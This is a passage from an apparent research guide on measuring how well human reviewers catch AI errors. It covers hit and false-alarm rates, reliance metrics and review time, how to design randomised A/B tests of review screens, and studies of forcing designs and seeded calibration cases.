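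In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) report a change in the criterion that did not show up in accuracy. In their study, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

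Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. The response criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups given recommendations than in the group without AI, where it was an estimated 1.16. It did not change significantly in the group given tools but no recommendation. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but the same criterion as everyone else, so knowing more did not prevent the shift.

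In this experiment, a "hit" meant spotting a theme that was there, not catching an AI error. The lower criterion means people needed less evidence to say a theme was present, which isn't the same as needing less evidence to accept the AI's answer. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because the usual measures of performance and reliance don't reveal it. They warn that in high-stakes work a lower threshold raises the risk of false accusations. It is less clear whether the shift did any harm in the word task. If themes were present half the time and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion would be 0, and the recommendation groups were closer to 0.

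d′ is also a very noisy measure of an individual reviewer when there are few calibration cases. A reviewer who catches all the wrong outputs has an H of 1, which makes z(H) infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues describe, adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total. Suppose a proctor correctly upholds 15 right alerts and catches all 5 wrong ones. The corrected H is 5.5/6, the corrected F is 0.5/16, and d′ is about 3.2. If the same proctor misses one wrong alert, d′ drops to about 2.5, a larger change than the difference between Versions A and B.

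### The reviewer's first answer

H shows how many wrong outputs the reviewer caught, but not why the reviewer accepted the rest. A proctor may have judged the recording correctly and then deferred to the alert, or may have been unable to judge it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what answer the reviewer would have given without seeing the AI's output.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) obtain it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with an answer-first design that lets people revise their answers. This yields two measures:

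- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer, out of those where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a proctor's first answer is right on 60 of 100 wrong alerts, and the proctor sticks to it in 45 of those cases, so RSR is 75%. If the proctor never revises an answer that agrees with the alert, the proctor accepts 55 wrong alerts. In 15 of them, the alert led the proctor to drop a correct answer, and a screen that reduced anchoring could help. In the other 40, the proctor would have made the same mistake without the alert, so training or better evidence is more likely to help than a different screen.

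Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's, since nobody can tell which one the person relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule. The rule makes sense for studying reliance, but it excludes those 40 alerts, and a wrongly accused candidate is harmed whether the proctor deferred to the software or agreed with it independently. An organisation therefore needs H as well as RSR.

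In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% but did not significantly change RSR, which was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more often, because that would have reduced RSR. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05) and the experiment could easily have missed a small fall in RSR. The AI was also right on exactly half of the reviews people saw, although its normal accuracy was 86%, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave with an AI that is usually right.

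*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) shows that recording people's first answers also lets researchers compare their final decisions with the best that anyone could do by combining those first answers with the AI's. But asking for a first answer changes the review. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their own guess, and that many real jobs don't include an independent judgment before the AI's. An organisation that adds the question to both versions of a screen to measure reliance is no longer testing the screen it plans to use.

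Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, and ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR). Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which has the same weakness as the override rate. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowdworkers, so these measures have had little testing on professional reviewers.

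### Review time

Review time is the time from the case appearing on screen to the reviewer's decision. It measures how much of reviewers' time each case takes, but organisations may also treat a long review time as a sign of care. That would be reasonable if longer reviews were generally better.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three most relevant passages, and a third against an AI-written explanation of the answer. The last four rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the reported averages.

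| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (H) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (F) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All three groups were similar in d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they differed greatly in criterion, which measures how readily people accept an answer. People who saw passages took over a quarter less time and still caught about four in five wrong answers. People who saw an AI explanation were even faster but missed about six in ten wrong answers. Measuring only review time would not have shown that the explanations, unlike the passages,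 made people miss more errors.

The results also depend on how many answers were wrong. If 10% of answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at about 92%, and the passage group the least, at about 84%.

Some features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect of the explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but prompted that AI to justify the answer whether or not it was right. The participants were members of the public with little reason to care about the data. The reported times cover only the answers that people judged correctly, so they exclude every case in which someone hastily accepted a wrong answer.

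Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found longer review times instead of shorter ones, and again no benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, although this result was exploratory and times varied widely. Explanations also tended to increase reliance on the AI, including when it was wrong.

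Measured review time also depends on when the timer starts. In this experiment, the explanation appeared word by word, and the timer started only when the text was complete. The extra time therefore excludes any reading people did while the words were appearing. They may have spent that time rereading or puzzling over an overblown argument.

Other experiments also found that review can be faster without being less accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who hasn't responded. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking the work of AI agents helped people find errors faster and made them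 more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

This doesn't mean organisations can safely cut the time reviewers have. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners had less time for the same work, whereas the people with passages or a legal assistant had less work to do. A fall in review time is therefore worrying only if the task hasn't become easier.

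Fixed time limits don't account for this difference. One online compliance guide to Article 14 recommends flagging reviewers who consistently take less than 60 seconds per case, on the grounds that they are unlikely to be reviewing meaningfully. It allows organisations to adjust the threshold for simpler cases and accepts that an experienced reviewer may be both fast and well informed. The 60-second figure is the guide's own, and Article 14 sets no minimum. All three groups in the experiment by Irons and colleagues averaged less than 60 seconds per answer, including the one that checked the full article and was right 86% of the time. A 60-second threshold would also be far too low for a benefit claim with 40 pages of documents.

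Reviewers can also easily meet a minimum review time by leaving the case open on the screen. Peh and colleagues record how long their candidates take but leave it out of the score, because someone who sends the AI's work on unread will always be the fastest.

When an organisation tests a response delay or a minimum dwell time, longer review time isn't evidence of better review, because the new screen makes people take longer whether or not they use the time to check. If the average rises from 15 seconds to 22 after the organisation adds a 20-second minimum, most reviewers may just be waiting for the button to work. The delay takes up reviewers' time, and only H and F can show whether it improves their review.

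## Setting up a randomised test of two interface versions

Suppose an exam provider wants to test a 20-second minimum dwell time for both the uphold and reject buttons. It has to decide what effect it is looking for, who gets which screen, how many judgments it needs and when to stop the test.

### The hypothesis and the outcomes

A useful hypothesis specifies one change, one main outcome and the smallest effect worth having. Here, the hypothesis could be that the wait raises H, the share of wrong alerts that proctors override, from 50% to 65%. If the new screen also added a confidence score, a good result wouldn't show which change had caused it.

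The provider should choose the main outcome in advance. A team that compares two identical screens on five unrelated outcomes, each at the 5% significance level, has about a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. H is the natural choice for a change meant to help proctors catch errors, but the provider should also set a limit on F, the share of right alerts that proctors override. If 10% of alerts are wrong, a 1.7-point rise in F would cancel the accuracy gained from a 15-point rise in H.

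Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Electronic Health Record Interventions*, also recommend measuring "balancing outcomes", meaning the harms a change might plausibly cause, along with its effects on workload and cost. For the exam, these could include the backlog of unreviewed sessions and the number of appeals from candidates. Before the test starts, the provider should write down how bad each would have to get for the test to stop.

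### Randomising cases, reviewers or teams

Randomising cases gives the largest number of units, thousands of alerts instead of perhaps 40 proctors. Each proctor also uses both screens, so differences in skill between proctors largely cancel out. Pletcher and colleagues advise using a random-number generator rather than a substitute such as odd and even record numbers, which staff can predict and which may be linked to other features of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a court experiment that used such a substitute, showing a judge a risk tool's recommendation only on even-numbered cases.

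The main problem with randomising cases is carry-over, where a reviewer's experience of one version changes how they work on the other. A proctor who has to wait on half the alerts may get used to watching the recording and watch it for the other half too. Suppose proctors would catch 50% of wrong alerts if they only ever used the old screen and 65% if they only ever used the new one. Proctors who switch between the two all day might catch 56% and 62%. The test would show a gain of 6 points, even though using only the new screen would bring a gain of 15.

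*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models this for judges. In one version of the model, judges follow a tool more readily the more often they see it. Suppose judges follow the tool in 70% of disagreements when they see it on every case, and in 50% when they see it on half of cases. If following the tool every time would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points, then showing it on every case raises the rate by 14 points, but a test that shows each judge the tool on a random half of cases finds a rise of only 10. The same test overstates the effect if judges have a limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings, because they then follow a smaller share of them as they see more.

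Carry-over is hard to rule out afterwards. The researchers who ran the court experiment tested for it and found none, but Raji and Liu point out that the test could only detect effects that depend on the order of the cases. After a few hundred cases, a judge who sees the recommendation half the time has had about the same exposure in any order, so reshuffling the cases would not reveal the effect of that exposure.

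Giving each proctor one screen for the whole test avoids this problem. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials that compared decisions with and without algorithmic advice. Researchers randomised the decision-makers in 189 of these trials and individual decisions in 52. The disadvantage of randomising proctors is that there are far fewer of them than cases, so chance could easily put the more careful ones in one group.

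In small tests, that disadvantage can outweigh the bias from carry-over. Wang and Baiocchi simulated a situation in which people become more compliant the more advice they see, and compared randomising decisions with randomising people to start or stop getting advice at different times. Randomising people gave unbiased estimates, but they varied so much that they were more accurate overall only with more than about 175 decision-makers when carry-over was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. Part of that variation comes from the staggered timing, and a plain split into two groups would need fewer people. An exam provider with 40 proctors might reasonably randomise cases if it were testing something like a new colour for the alert. But a minimum dwell time is supposed to change habits, so carry-over is likely and randomising proctors is safer.

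In a crossover design, each proctor uses one screen for several weeks and then the other, in random order. It cancels out differences between proctors, but habits from the first period may last into the second.

If proctors sit together and discuss the new screen, the provider may need to randomise whole teams. There are even fewer teams than proctors, and people move between them. Pletcher and colleagues describe a hospital trial of suggested orders for patients with chronic lung disease. The investigators considered randomising teams but decided against it because there were only a few, they differed a lot, and the records system didn't fully specify who belonged to each one. They randomised hospital stays instead and planned to deal with carry-over in the analysis.

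### How many judgments

Suppose the provider wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in H from 50% to 65% (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If all judgments were independent, the number of wrong calibration cases needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Smaller effects are much more expensive to detect. A rise half as large, from 50% to 57.5%, would take about 690 judgments per group.

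Judgments by the same proctor aren't independent, because a careful proctor tends to catch most of the errors and a careless one tends to miss them. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of judgments needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of wrong calibration cases per proctor and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same proctor. With 20 such cases per proctor and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Each group then needs about 483 judgments, which requires 25 proctors. If wrong calibration cases make up 2% of the work, each group has to review about 24,000 cases, or roughly 1,000 per proctor.

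| Wrong calibration cases per proctor | Design effect | Judgments per group | Proctors per group | All cases per group, at 2% seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 233 | 47 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 483 | 25 | 24,000 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 983 | 20 | 49,000 |

A provider with 40 proctors would need the bottom row, with about 2,500 cases per proctor. Extra cases are a poor substitute for extra proctors because one proctor's judgments, however many there are, never provide more information than 1/ρ independent judgments, which is 10 in this example. A test with fewer than 17 proctors per group could therefore never reach 80% power.

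The same limit makes F hard to check. A rise in F from 2% to 4% would more than cancel the gain from the higher H, but detecting it takes about 1,140 independent judgments of right outputs per group. The provider doesn't need to plant all of these, because auditors can recheck the alerts that proctors reject in ordinary work. But the test needs at least 114 proctors per group if the correlation is 0.1 for these judgments too, or about 25 if it is 0.02. The provider should estimate both correlations from past work before choosing the test's size. It can also measure each proctor's H and F before the test and adjust for them, which removes some of the variation between proctors.

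### Duration, novelty and stopping

At 50 alerts a day, each proctor takes four weeks to review 1,000 cases. That may be too short a test, because people can respond differently to a screen when it is new. A proctor might spend the 20 seconds watching the recording in the first week but checking messages by the eighth. Reviews can also improve over time if the new screen confuses people until they learn to use it.

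Wang and Baiocchi separate these changes by having people start at different times. Suppose some proctors get the new screen in week 1, some get it in week 8 and some never get it. In week 8, the proctors without it catch 50% of wrong alerts, those who have just received it catch 65%, and those who have had it since week 1 catch 56%. The immediate effect is a gain of 15 points, but habituation has removed 9, leaving a lasting gain of 6. All three groups review alerts from the same week, so harder alerts can't explain the decline. Wang and Baiocchi also propose withdrawing the new version from some people to see whether it has left them better or worse at the task than people who never had it.

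Only 51 of the 274 trials reviewed tested whether effects changed with repeated exposure or persisted after researchers removed the advice. Splitting 40 proctors into several groups would leave very few in each, so a small provider might do better to run a longer test with two groups and decide in advance to base the main result on the later weeks.

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of cases beforehand and analyse the results once. If a team instead makes five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Teams that want to check early can use a stricter threshold for each check.

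Pletcher and colleagues think hospitals can be more flexible than drug researchers about stopping a trial early, because hospitals usually want to decide whether to adopt the change locally. They suggest that the board monitoring the trial should include clinical and operational leaders as well as statisticians, and should still allow for random variation in the results. The lung disease trial stopped early after its board considered estimates of the probable benefit and harm.

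### How often to insert calibration cases

A higher seeding rate would make the test much shorter. If wrong calibration cases made up 10% of the work instead of 2%, each group would need to review about 4,800 cases instead of 24,000. But people miss more errors when errors are rare, so changing the rate also changes H.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. Many real screening jobs involve even rarer targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

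Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers there, whereas radiologists had missed 30% in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

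These rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, and a criterion (c) of about −0.3 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the clinic. In the clinic, the radiologists seem to have needed more evidence before flagging a case, and they may also have been worse at telling cases with cancer from cases without it. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, and Evans and colleagues accept that another factor could have contributed. They argue that motivation is unlikely to be that factor, because radiologists should have tried harder with what they thought were real patients.

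Planted cases can also train the people they are meant to test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a T or an O among similar letters, and mixed 50 extra targets into 150 ordinary trials. When all the extra targets were of one type, students found more of that type in the ordinary trials but no more of the other. In another experiment, frequently planted targets helped even when students got no feedback on them. Eye tracking suggested students looked first at shapes resembling the targets they had seen most. If an exam provider planted only false alerts caused by unfamiliar keyboards, its proctors might get better at spotting those but no better at spotting other errors.

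False alarms stayed very rare in these experiments, so the extra targets seem to have improved discrimination. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found a less useful change. In an experiment with imitation tumours, they added many images with targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and told people they had done so. People found more targets than under a system with two readers per image, but they also raised more false alarms, and d′ was about the same. The number of readers also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the added images. It does suggest that planting many targets can make reviewers more willing to override without improving their discrimination.

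The right seeding rate therefore depends on how common errors already are. If 10% of alerts are wrong, seeding wrong calibration cases as 2% of the work raises the overall share of errors to only about 12%. If 0.3% are wrong, the same seeding makes errors nearly eight times as common. Both groups in an A/B test should get the same rate to keep the comparison fair, but a high rate could still hide a benefit of the new screen by making proctors with the old one more alert than usual.

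Airports have long used a similar method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to images of passengers' bags. The software makes threats appear more often, gives screeners regular feedback and records how many of the fictional threats they find. At many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

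The average hit rate at the airport in the study was 88%, but it isn't clear how well that predicts the detection of real threats. Screeners rated 34% of the images as containing an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun in plain view on top of a small purse. Someone who recognises the fakes can score well without searching properly. The hit rate (H) also doesn't account for false alarms (F). An exam provider that copied the method for an A/B test should probably hold back feedback until the test ends, since immediate feedback is a form of training and could hide the effect of the interface.

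### Consent and secrecy

Reviewers can agree to a test without knowing which cases belong to it. All 14 radiologists in the mammogram study gave written consent, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study. Evans and colleagues gave each old mammogram a fictitious name, identity number and date of birth, keeping only the true birth year, and blocked these mammograms from official reports. Radiologists learned that a mammogram was a study case if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

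An exam recording is harder to disguise because it shows the candidate's face and room. Recording volunteers who have agreed to this use would be better. The provider must also ensure that decisions on calibration cases don't affect real certificates or enter the data it uses to train the detector. Proctors should know in advance whether managers will see their individual scores. If they could lose their jobs over a low score, they may start rejecting anything that looks like a test.

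The candidates whose real alerts are reviewed on the new screen are also part of the experiment. Pletcher and colleagues explain that an ethics board may waive individual consent when asking everyone is impractical and the risk is minimal. A waiver is harder to justify if the change overrides professional judgment or departs from accepted standards. They recommend that a board review even trials that a hospital regards as routine quality improvement. An exam provider without such a board could ask someone outside the project to review the trial.

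### The alert tests at NYU Langone

*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes how NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, tested changes to alerts in its electronic health records. The number of alerts had grown from 13 to 117 in five years, and clinicians were ignoring many of them. The alerts were reminders, not AI predictions, but the tests involved most of the practical problems of an A/B test in a live system.

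The team included doctors and nurses who specialise in health information systems, implementation scientists, software and data analysts, a statistician and project staff. They built a way to randomise alerts within the records system, chose safety measures before each launch and tracked what clinicians clicked almost in real time. They also worked with the ethics board so that they could usually certify these projects as quality improvement themselves, without a board review. This let them move quickly, but it is less cautious than what Pletcher and colleagues recommend.

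The first test concerned an alert that prompted nurses to order flu vaccines for eligible inpatients. Nurses accepted it only 2% of the time, and interviews showed that many thought they weren't allowed to order the vaccine themselves. The team wrote a new version that said no doctor's signature was needed, and randomised about 4,000 patients to the old or new wording for five weeks. The alert fired 23.6 times per patient per day with the old wording and 23.1 times with the new, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The same nurse could see both versions on the same day, so carry-over may have hidden some of the effect.

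The null result led the team to look more closely at how the alert worked, and they found that a dismissed alert came back the next time the nurse filed patient information. The team removed the dismiss button and set the accept button to place the vaccine order automatically. Firings fell to 8.4 per patient per day. They then switched the alert off in units where it wasn't appropriate, such as the anaesthesia recovery unit, and let nurses silence it temporarily by giving a reason. Firings fell to 7.3.

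The fall from 23.1 to 7.3 comes from before-and-after comparisons. Austrian and colleagues didn't randomise these redesigns because they were confident that the changes would help and didn't want to delay them. That seems reasonable, since the changes directly removed causes of repeat firing and the fall was very large. But the figures come from different months, so they don't show exactly how much of the fall the redesigns caused. Despite fewer firings, vaccination compliance at discharge was no higher after the two redesigns (87.7% and 89.0%) than during the randomised test (90.8%).

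The second set of tests used an alert that reminded outpatient doctors to counsel or treat patients who smoked. The team randomised whole practices to messages about the payment for counselling, the quality of care or the institution's priorities. Later rounds added images to the messages, then compared the payment message with no image, one image or two. Over three rounds of four to five weeks each, neither the wording nor the images made a significant difference to how often doctors accepted the alert.

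A simple comparison would have suggested otherwise, because in the first round doctors accepted 27% of alerts with the payment message and 21% of those with the quality message. But the practices that got the payment message were already accepting 26% before the test, compared with 21% in the other group. The team hadn't checked these baseline rates before starting. They corrected for the imbalance with a multilevel model, which allows each practice its own usual acceptance rate.

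After the correction, the odds of acceptance with the payment message were 0.89 times those with the institutional message, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.67. Doctors accepted about 25% of alerts with the institutional message, so the interval corresponds to an acceptance rate of roughly 14% to 36% with the payment message. The test covered nearly 27,000 alerts, but it randomised by practice, so they were equivalent to far fewer independent observations. The test therefore doesn't show that wording has no effect.

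The tests had other problems. The hospital system reorganised its practices, which disrupted the original assignment, and the team discovered that the records system reported data by department, not by practice. No group kept the original smoking alert. Austrian and colleagues now check baseline rates before randomising and recommend randomising at the level the records system uses to report data.

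Acceptance was a sensible outcome to measure for these alerts, because counselling a smoker or vaccinating an eligible patient is usually right. But the tests included no alerts known to be wrong, so they provide little evidence of whether clinicians accepted the right ones. With the redesigned flu alert, for example, a nurse who clicked "accept" just to clear the screen now placed an order, and the system counted it as an acceptance whether or not the patient should have had the vaccine.

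## Experiments that make reviewers wait

In laboratory experiments, researchers decide in advance which outputs will be wrong, so they can see whether a wait changes how people treat wrong advice, right advice or both. The NYU Langone tests did not provide this information. But most participants in laboratory experiments are online workers or students who spend less than an hour on an unfamiliar task, so the results are a better guide to how reviewers respond to a new screen at first than after months of use.

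### Slow algorithms, good and bad

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (2019), Park, Barber and colleagues tested whether a slower response helps people judge an algorithm's advice. In online and in-person experiments, people did simple visual recognition tasks with help from an algorithm that answered quickly for some and slowly for others. People who got slow responses followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less.

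This result is promising because a wait that only made people warier would have made them follow both kinds of algorithm less. Interviews from the in-person experiments suggest that the result came about because participants often used the wait as intended, to reflect on the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

However, reviewers usually have to tell one algorithm's right outputs from its wrong ones, which is different from telling a good algorithm from a bad one. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts, 100 of them wrong, and adding a delay leads proctors to believe that the detector is good. They now uphold 98% of both right and wrong alerts, instead of 95%. Their accuracy rises from 86% to 88%, but they catch only two wrong alerts instead of five. Park and colleagues suggest that a slower response may be worthwhile for decisions as important as parole. A parole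 board would also need to know whether the wait helps it spot the prisoners whom a generally good algorithm is wrong about.

### A 30-second wait among three forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues tested how people handle individual AI errors. They showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers in the United States, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. Participants chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get the whole replacement right about 1% of the time. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

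The experiment tested three forcing designs. In the "wait" design, people saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. In the "update" design, they answered first and could then revise. In the "on demand" design, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. A sixth condition had no AI. Each participant worked with two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, three of which had wrong suggestions.

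| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a statistically significant amount when people chose which ingredient to remove. But wrong suggestions cut the share of right choices from 49% to 8% with ordinary explanations, and forcing recovered less than half of that loss. For the whole replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

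Forcing made no significant difference to performance across all the questions. The reported averages give a rough idea of why. Overall performance was 56% with ordinary explanations and 57% with forcing. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people must have removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing when the AI was right. With forcing, H (the share of wrong outputs overridden) rose from 36% to 52% and F (the share of right outputs overridden) rose from 28% to 33%, which raised d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5. People apparently became readier to override and a little better at telling when they should, though they were still poor at it.

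Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only 10% of the suggestions had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered the share of correct choices from about 66% to 63%. The 5-point loss on correct suggestions is inferred from rounded averages, so it might not be real. But an organisation with an accurate AI system should check for such a loss before adding a wait to every case.

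The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from waiting. The significant results are for the three forcing designs combined. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment was too small to show that they worked equally well. The analysis of wrong suggestions covered 663 decisions across five designs, or about 133 for each. Even if the decisions were independent, two designs would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 30-second wait could therefore have been much better or worse than answering first.

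People rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also reported slightly less trust in the AI (3.72 against 3.91) and slightly less desire to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. The more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. An organisation that chooses between two review screens by asking its reviewers which they prefer could therefore pick the one with which they miss more errors.

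Buçinca and colleagues also looked at need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking, and split participants at the median score. Among people with a high need for cognition, forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The high group was also the only one to get the whole replacement right significantly more often when the AI was wrong, rising from 2% to 11%. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing designs could widen the gap between people who already do well and people who don't.

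The evidence for such a gap is fairly weak. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is about the same size in both. People with a low need for cognition improved nearly as much as those with a high need at choosing the right ingredient after a wrong suggestion (from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29%). The two groups differed more clearly in their ratings. People with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, so the reviewers who benefit most from a wait may also be the ones who complain about it. People with a low need rated the two kinds of design about the same.

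### More time with the answer on screen

The "wait" design gave people extra time before they saw the AI's answer. Rastogi and colleagues instead gave it while the answer was in view, as a minimum dwell time would. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts such as weekly study time, absences and past failures. They practised on 15 cases with feedback and were led to expect an AI that was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 new cases with the AI's prediction visible. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. Everyone worked at all four durations, in randomly ordered blocks.

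In eight of the cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction of medium difficulty, expecting trained participants to know enough to spot the error. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Disagreement rose by an estimated 1 percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). For the other 28 predictions, disagreement stayed at about 10% however long people had.

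This is some of the best evidence that extra time can improve discrimination, because people disagreed more with the planted errors without disagreeing more with the other predictions. The results for the AI's own errors are less encouraging. The predictions were right in 21 of the 36 cases, so seven of the 28 unaltered predictions must have been wrong. If people disagreed with 10% of those 28, they rejected about three. Even if all three rejected predictions were wrong, people missed more than half of the AI's own errors, and having more time made no visible difference. Those errors were probably harder to spot, since the facts that misled the AI would have misled the participants too.

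Participants also had to answer within the time they were given, and 39 of the 47 reported using all of it at least occasionally. The improvement between 10 and 25 seconds may therefore have come from relieving time pressure, which is different from making an unhurried person wait. A pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) supports this reading. Its 28 participants relied more on AI advice under time pressure, with an average reliance score of 0.54, compared with 0.48 without it. A proctor with a long queue might similarly benefit from a lighter workload. Locking the buttons for 20 seconds would not shorten the queue, and could make the proctor feel more rushed on the cases that need longer.

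### More time for doubtful cases

The second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues tested their proposal to give people more time when the AI's confidence is low. The task was the same, but the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so the 479 participants had information that it lacked. The AI's confidence was low in half of the 40 cases. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups.

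| | Time per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 s | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 17.5 s | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 s or 25 s | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time based on confidence | 25 s if low, 10 s if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time based on confidence, with "low" or "high" shown | 25 s if low, 10 s if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

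Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, and the AI alone scored 60%. Giving people 25 seconds on the doubtful cases instead of 17.5 barely changed how often they caught the AI's errors there (37.5% against 36.4%). People caught significantly more of those errors when a label also showed that the AI's confidence was low. But no group saw the label without the changes in timing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the label alone would have worked as well. The improvement also affected only about ten of the 40 cases, so a gain of six or seven points there could do little for overall accuracy.

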